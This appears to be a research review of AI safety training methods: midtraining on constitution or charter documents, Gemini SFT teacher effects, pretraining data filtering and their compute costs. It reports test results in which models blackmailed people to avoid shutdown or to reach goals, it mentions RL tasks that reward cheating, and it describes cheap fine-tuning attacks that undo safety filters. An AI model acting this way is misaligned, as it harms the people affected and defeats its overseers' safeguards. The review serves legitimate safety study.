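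$$T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{fine-tuning only}} - T_{\text{midtraining only}} + T_{\text{neither}} > 0$$

T is the strength of the trait. Suppose it is 0.2 with neither midtraining nor fine-tuning, 0.3 with fine-tuning only, 0.5 with midtraining only and 0.6 with both. The sum is 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0, because fine-tuning adds 0.1 with or without midtraining. Midtraining therefore hasn't changed the effect of fine-tuning, even though the score is highest with both. In the replication, six of the twelve combinations of model and trait were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five showed no significant effect. The strongest results for the two traits came from different models.

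Results on serious misbehaviour were more favourable. The test gives a model tasks such as handling a company's email, where it can blackmail someone or do other harm to reach its goal. Li, Wichers and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, misbehaved 68% of the time at first, 48% after fine-tuning alone and 5% after both midtraining and fine-tuning. Baines and colleagues tested the released models and got nearly the same rates. For the newer Qwen3-32B, however, they found that midtraining added much less, lowering the rate from 14% to 11%.

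They then replaced some of the good fine-tuning responses with responses that violated the spec. These are the misbehaviour rates for Qwen2.5:

| Share of contrary responses | With midtraining | Without midtraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 44% |
| 2% | 31% | 65% |

With 20% contrary responses, even the midtrained model was back at 67%, about the original assistant's level. Qwen3 was much less sensitive and reached its original level only with 80% contrary responses.

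Li, Wichers and colleagues present midtraining as fairly robust to contrary data. But in the chart behind that claim, the midtrained Qwen2.5 already misbehaves about half the time before any contrary responses are added. Another chart in the paper gives 5% for the same condition. A model that starts at 50% has little room to get worse, which would make midtraining look robust.

Even so, midtraining held up better in the replication than in the shipping task. At 2% contrary data, it still halved the rate of misbehaviour, and it helped at every level tested. Part of the reason may be that the other 98% of the responses supported the spec, whereas in the shipping task they were neutral. That can't be the whole explanation, because a learner that simply counted evidence would hardly be affected by one bad response among 49 good ones.

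### Constitution documents at Anthropic

Anthropic reported a more lasting effect in its own models. In a fictional test, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would fix this without using similar scenarios. In one approach, they trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the values and character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well and explain their reasons. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

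Researchers tested whether the effect would last by preparing four versions of a Claude Haiku-class model, Haiku being Anthropic's small model. One had only ordinary fine-tuning. The other three were first trained on the constitution documents and then had ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning on harmlessness, or fine-tuning on questions about Claude's values. All four then went through RL on tasks designed to make them harmless. The versions trained on the documents kept their advantage and continued to improve.

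Among versions of these models trained on different sets of documents, those that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less. In the shipping task, by contrast, a model could recall the charter perfectly and still fail to follow it.

Kutasov and colleagues explain the original problem in a way that fits both findings. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of chats, so it didn't cover situations where the model acts on its own with tools. They argue that in those situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI in a dramatic story behaves. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one test when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. On this account, documents matter most in situations that later training doesn't cover.

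### Whether later training helps or opposes the documents

In OpenAI's 2026 experiment with Tice and colleagues' documents, the effect mostly faded after reasoning training. Alignment on most of the chat tests improved during RL on mathematics, code and reasoning, and this mattered more than which documents the model had read, except on questions close to the documents. The results look hard to reconcile with Anthropic's, but the experiments differed in several ways.

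The most important difference is probably the later training. Anthropic's RL rewarded harmlessness, which pushed in the same direction as the constitution documents, and the documents' effect lasted. OpenAI's RL rewarded only correct answers, and the effect mostly faded. The 164 contrary examples in the shipping task pushed in the opposite direction, and the effect nearly disappeared. The closest real equivalent to those examples is RL tasks that reward cheating, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their documents would stop a model from learning to cheat in such tasks.

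Fine-tuning on unrelated data can remove the effect of training on documents when there are few of them. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that associated AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for one trained on questions and answers. This advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction data. The effect of the charter documents survived 100 million tokens of general instruction data, but that model was trained on 190 million tokens of charter documents, compared with about 5 million tokens of compassion documents.

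The documents also differed in content. Tice and colleagues' documents describe various fictional AIs in particular dilemmas, while Anthropic's describe Claude, the character that the model later learns to play, and give reasons for its values. OpenAI suggests trying documents about a model's own spec, or ones that reason about how to follow it. OpenAI's negative result may therefore apply to one kind of document rather than to midtraining in general.

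Fine-tuning examples can also include reasons, which greatly reduced misbehaviour in Anthropic's experiments. Kutasov and colleagues first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted temptations much like those in the tests. This lowered the misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%, but the rate fell to about 3% when the assistant's responses also discussed its values. Training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advised users about their own ethical dilemmas worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of the temptation scenarios.

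Adding reasons might also help with the shipping examples, which contained only an answer. Baines and colleagues added a line to the ambiguous examples in which the dispatcher signed off "under the Charter", and it had no strong effect. However, the sign-off didn't explain why the answer was right, and the test used a 12-billion-parameter model.

Nobody has yet trained the same model on a single set of documents and then compared the effects of supportive, neutral and contrary RL. For now, the direction of later training is the most plausible explanation for the conflicting results, but the type and number of documents could account for some of it.

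### Where Gemini's safety behaviour comes from

These studies all test the effect of adding something to a model's training. In a series of 2026 posts, Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team instead started with finished Gemini models and investigated which training stage their behaviour came from.

Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* compared the released Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had received only Gemini's usual SFT after pretraining. The released models had also been through the rest of post-training. The tests covered ethical dilemmas, unsafe answers, over-refusal and cheating on a programming task, along with 50,000 real user prompts. The SFT-only models scored much like the released ones on all of these tests.

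This finding surprised the team, which now regards SFT as a good place to intervene. The team warns that the finding may not hold for other model families or later versions of Gemini. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining, since both models had the same pretraining. It doesn't rule out a role for RL either, because the responses used in SFT may come from an earlier model that learned its behaviour through RL.

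Google DeepMind's post *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes an attempt to add good traits to Gemini 3 Flash using both documents and conversations. Fine-tuning on conversations that demonstrated the traits worked well, even in tests unlike the training data, such as long exchanges with a user whose delusions escalate. Midtraining on documents was better at teaching the model to state the traits, but the first midtrained models could list them without reliably showing them in conversation.

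Midtraining was also difficult. The team spent many weeks without a positive result and often damaged the model's general abilities. Starting from a pretrained model instead of a finished assistant seemed to help.

When the team wrote example conversations in which the model asked for clarification of vague requests, the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Each example was reasonable on its own, but the data contained too many of them.

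### Deleting examples and replacing responses

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that when a model learns a bad habit from SFT, deleting the examples that show the habit often works poorly. The team studied three habits of Gemini 3 Flash after SFT: expressing negative emotion when a user repeatedly calls it wrong, doubting that the year is 2026, and using blackmail in a contrived test.

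The team started with 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and collected several sets of responses from different models, called teachers. The original set came from two open reasoning models. Other sets came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. The team then fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each set in turn.

Date confusion and blackmail persisted when the teacher was Gemini, but not with the other teachers. The pretrained model was the same each time, so pretraining alone cannot be the cause. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the prompts changed from Gemini's to Olmo's, and the choice of teacher had little effect on it.

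Next, the team looked for the prompts responsible. For date confusion, these were the 734 prompts where a response mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 where a response involved role-play. Let S be one of these groups. Training on Gemini's responses r outside S and the original responses r′ inside it means minimising

$$-\sum_{p \notin S} \log P_\theta(r_p \mid p) \;-\; \sum_{p \in S} \log P_\theta(r'_p \mid p)$$

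This removed the habit. Deleting the prompts in S instead, which drops the second sum, had almost no effect. The first sum still trains the model on thousands of Gemini responses, and the remaining data has no examples of a different way to handle dates or role-play. The model therefore handles them in a way that fits everything else it has learned from Gemini.

A small group of responses could also introduce a habit. Using Gemini's responses for only the prompts in S, and the original responses for the rest, was enough to bring the habit back. Blackmail spread especially easily. It increased when the team replaced the responses to only 89 prompts, less than 1% of the data, where either Gemini or the original teacher had refused a request from a safety dataset. The team suspects that much of Gemini's blackmail comes from a general readiness to play a role, which many kinds of response can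 pass on.

Like the shipping task, this shows that a few informative examples can change behaviour across a much larger dataset. Here a developer can use this to correct a habit by supplying better responses to the right few hundred prompts. Finding those prompts is the hard part, and the team did it partly by guessing.

It's still unclear why the habits survive deleting examples of them from the data. Google DeepMind considers seven explanations and has evidence against some of them. Subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a teacher's traits from unrelated data, is unlikely because it requires both models to start from the same initial weights, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did not. The model also doesn't seem to acquire a single general "Gemini" personality, since the three habits responded differently to the same changes. Two explanations remain plausible. The rest of the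 data may contain milder versions of the habit that a filter can't detect, or the model may infer from the remaining responses what kind of assistant would have written them.

Google DeepMind saw a similar limit with habits of style. In its work on positive traits, it removed the synthetic conversations in which the assistant began by directly judging the user's premise, then retrained the model. The retrained model still began that way 41% of the time, down from 52%.

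## What each intervention costs

A first attempt at either stage costs little compared with pretraining itself, but a second attempt costs far more in pretraining than in fine-tuning. Google DeepMind's team could replace a few hundred fine-tuning responses, retrain Gemini and see which habits went away. A team that suspects the pretraining data has to pretrain a new model to test each guess.

### A worked example

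Training a model takes roughly this many arithmetic operations:

$$C \approx 6PD$$

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust the parameters. The models in the biology experiment of O'Brien and colleagues had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, which gives

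$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^{9}) \times (550 \times 10^{9}) \approx 2.3 \times 10^{22}$$

Tice and colleagues trained models of the same size on the same amount of ordinary text, so both teams can use one run for comparison.

| Step | Tokens | Operations | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and midtraining | 550 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 100% |
| Training on synthetic documents throughout | 5.5 billion | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | 1% |
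| Biology filter with classifier | – | 2.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.83% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4 billion | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 0.7% |
| Short final stage of continued pretraining | 1 billion | 4.1 × 10¹⁹ | 0.2% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning on biology papers | 305 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 0.06% |

O'Brien and colleagues estimate the filter's share of training compute at 0.83%. Their total of 3.1 × 10²² operations for the training run includes calculations that their software repeated to save memory. Without those repeats, the total would be 2.3 × 10²² and the filter's share about 1.2%.

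The fine-tuning figure is low for a current model. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which describes a relative of Olmo 3, reports 3.4 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning for the ordinary assistant and 47.6 billion for the version that reasons before it answers. The larger figure would be nearly 9% of the run in the table. But most fine-tuning has nothing to do with safety. Only 5% to 7% of the conversations Tice and colleagues used were safety examples, so the safety part of their fine-tuning amounted to about 0.04% or 0.05% of the run.

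### Running a filter over the training data

About two thirds of the filter's compute went into preparing the classifier. Llama models labelled web pages and rewrote scientific papers as lectures, exams and articles, so that the classifier would recognise dangerous biology outside journals. The compute for this preparation doesn't have to grow with the training data.

The cost of running the classifier does. A classifier with p parameters needs about 2p operations per token, since it only makes predictions. If it reads a fraction f of the training text, its cost as a share of training is

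$$\frac{2pfD}{6PD} = \frac{fp}{3P}$$

ModernBERT-Large has 395 million parameters, so running it on all the text would have added about 1.9% to the training run's compute. The keyword list sent it only a small part of the text, which reduced the added compute to about 0.3%. When training a model with 32 billion parameters, running ModernBERT-Large on all the text would add only 0.4%. But a classifier as large as the model being trained would add a third, which helps explain why Chen and colleagues at Anthropic chose a small one.

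Filtering took more chip time than its operation count suggests. O'Brien and colleagues report that it took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours, which is 18% of the roughly 15,600 needed to train one model. The keyword search runs on ordinary processors, so the H100s may have sat idle for much of that time. At the $1.75 per chip-hour that Tice and colleagues assume, filtering would cost only about $5,000, and developers can train several models on the filtered data.

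The cost of filtering at the largest laboratories is hard to estimate. According to Rathi and Radford, most of them do some basic filtering for safety but seldom publish the details. The extra work may be small, because developers already sort their data by other criteria and a safety classifier would add one more pass over the same text. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the open-source Marin project assigned each of 18.7 billion documents to one of 40 topics and one of five quality bands.

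Labels may be a bigger problem than compute. Rathi and Radford used models far more capable than the ones they were training to help produce their labels, but a lab training the world's best model has no better model to use. The labels can be fairly crude, though. When Claude labelled whole documents and every token inherited its document's label, the resulting token filter was only slightly worse.

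### Revising an intervention

If a developer finds after training that the filter missed a subject, correcting the data means training a new model. In Tice and colleagues' setup, this takes about 20,000 H100 hours, or $35,000, including post-training. O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining under a compute contract worth $476,000, and their models performed well below others of the same size.

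Changing the synthetic documents in Tice and colleagues' short final stage takes far less compute, about 1% of a full run including the tuning that has to be repeated afterward. The stage takes around 36 chip-hours, estimated from its token count. The developer then has to repeat supervised fine-tuning, which takes about 145 hours, and preference tuning, which took five hours on six newer chips.

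For a larger model, time matters as much as money. Ettinger and colleagues report how long each stage of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took on 1,024 H100s. The whole process took 56 days and would have cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Their figures imply roughly the following delays.

| What the developer changes | What has to run again | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Everything | 56 days |
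| Midtraining data | Midtraining, long documents, post-training | 12 days |
| Fine-tuning data | Post-training | 9 days |

The nine days include searches for good training settings, and a developer repeating the process could skip some of that searching. Supervised fine-tuning took only about two of the nine days. A developer can also train the finished model a little further without repeating any earlier steps, and this may take only hours.

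Post-training can also require a lot of compute, and the largest laboratories now use large amounts of it for reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues later continued their reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips. Some methods, such as Lee and colleagues' distillation, are compute-intensive by design.

Small trial runs could lower the risk of having to filter twice. Held's team ran just over 1,000 small training experiments to decide how much of each kind of text to use, and a developer could test a filter in the same way. But a small model may not know enough for the test to be informative. Rathi and Radford had to rely on the loss for their models below 1.8 billion parameters, which were too weak for medical exams to show whether filtering had worked.

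Post-training attempts also take less compute, so researchers can make more of them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's automated researchers could make roughly 150 attempts at each failure in about 75 chip-hours, while Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one run of each version. Some of post-training's good results may simply reflect the greater number of attempts.

Delay is worst for harms that nobody anticipated. If users discover that a model is good at a new kind of fraud, a company that hosts the model can fine-tune it within days and replace it for everyone. With open weights, a fix reaches only people who download the new version. The International AI Safety Report, which O'Brien and colleagues quote, points out that nobody can recall the copies already in circulation. This makes a mistake in the filter more serious for an open-weight developer, who therefore has a reason to get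 it right before release.

### Labour and synthetic text

Published figures on red-teaming labour are scarce. After its 2022 crowdworker project, Anthropic reported more than 3,000 hours of human red-teaming for a classifier system that screens a model's prompts and responses. At an assumed $50 an hour, that work would cost more than $150,000, which is more than the cost of four of Tice and colleagues' training runs.

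Filters need human work too. O'Brien and colleagues' filter took little compute, but it relied on the WMDP datasets, which others had paid a lot to build. A crude filter needs much less of this work. Tice and colleagues, for example, wrote their list of AI-related terms by hand and checked it against 529 labelled documents.

Model-written examples cost very little. *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (2026) reports a cost of about 1.5 cents per synthetic conversation in which an assistant uses software tools, including those the pipeline rejected. At that rate, a dataset the size of WildJailbreak, with 262,000 examples, would cost about $4,000. The tool-use conversations weren't safety data, and safety examples may need more human checking. Even carefully checking each example can miss a problem, as Gemini's needless requests for clarification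 showed.

Synthetic documents for pretraining are a larger expense because there are so many of them. Tice and colleagues generated 14.9 million, about 11 billion tokens, roughly half of them about well-behaved AI. Several models wrote them, the largest open ones with 32 billion parameters. If a model of that size had written all the good examples, the writing would have taken

$$2 \times (32 \times 10^{9}) \times (5.5 \times 10^{9}) \approx 3.5 \times 10^{20}$$

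operations, about 1.5% of the training run. That is more than it cost to train on them, and it leaves out the prompts and any reasoning before each document.

Rewriting harmful pages can take far more compute. If Maini and colleagues used their 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write all 100 billion tokens of their safer text, it performed at least 1.6 × 10²¹ operations, about a quarter of the number needed to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens. Rewriting would be a much smaller share of the compute needed to train a larger model, and the text can be reused for training, as Sam and colleagues did.

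### Harmless text and lost abilities

The developer also loses any useful text that a filter removes. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list alone removed 8.42% of pretraining documents, compared with 0.94% when the classifier also had to rate a document more likely dangerous than not. If the classifier was right, about nine in ten of the documents the keyword list removed were harmless.

At that scale the loss hardly mattered, because the team had plenty of other text. It would matter more to a developer who needs nearly all the good text available. The same list might remove 1.6 billion documents from Held's collection. Adding a classifier keeps most of that text and takes little compute, so using the keyword list alone isn't worth the compute it saves unless missing a dangerous document would be very harmful.

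The biology filter barely lowered scores on standard benchmarks, but those benchmarks don't measure how much less useful the model becomes to a virologist. Some of this loss may be unavoidable. In discussing Roland and colleagues' removable modules, Anthropic warns that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them. It also notes that nobody has tested the modules at frontier scale, and that the experiments measured how well models predict text rather than how well they do real tasks.

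Refusal training also has side effects, such as refusing harmless requests, but a developer can correct this in the next round of fine-tuning. Restoring knowledge of a subject that was filtered out of the pretraining data requires training on the missing text.

### Who can apply each option

Only an organisation that pretrains its own model can filter the pretraining data, rewrite it or add reflections from the first token. Most companies that build products on open-weight models don't pretrain, so they inherit whatever the original developer left in the data. They can still ask for filtered models, or choose between developers based on their filtering, if developers publish what they removed.

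Anyone with the model's weights can carry out the other interventions, including supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning, circuit breaking and further training on synthetic documents. Tice and colleagues' final stage works on an existing base model, so a university group could apply it for a few hundred dollars. Customers of a fine-tuning service have less control, because the provider decides how to train on their examples.

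### The defender's cost and the attacker's

The same access lets an attacker undo the work. O'Brien and colleagues' attack took 34 chip-hours (17 hours on two chips), while running the filter took 2,880. At $1.75 per chip-hour, the attack cost about $60 and training the model cost $27,000, but the developer would have paid for most of that training anyway, so the filter is the fairer comparison.

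That ratio of 85 to one looks very unfavorable to the defender, but it doesn't measure what each side achieved with its compute. Filtering still had some effect after the attack, while circuit breaking had none. Fine-tuning for safety takes the defender about as much compute as this attack takes the attacker, so it uses less compute than filtering but also provides less protection.

The attacker's costs also depend on the data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that collecting good material for a biology attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars, hundreds of times the price of the computing, and require expert help. Public data remove that barrier, so Maiwald and colleagues could restore a protein model's knowledge of viruses for under $80. An attacker who succeeds can also publish the retrained weights, which others can then use for free.
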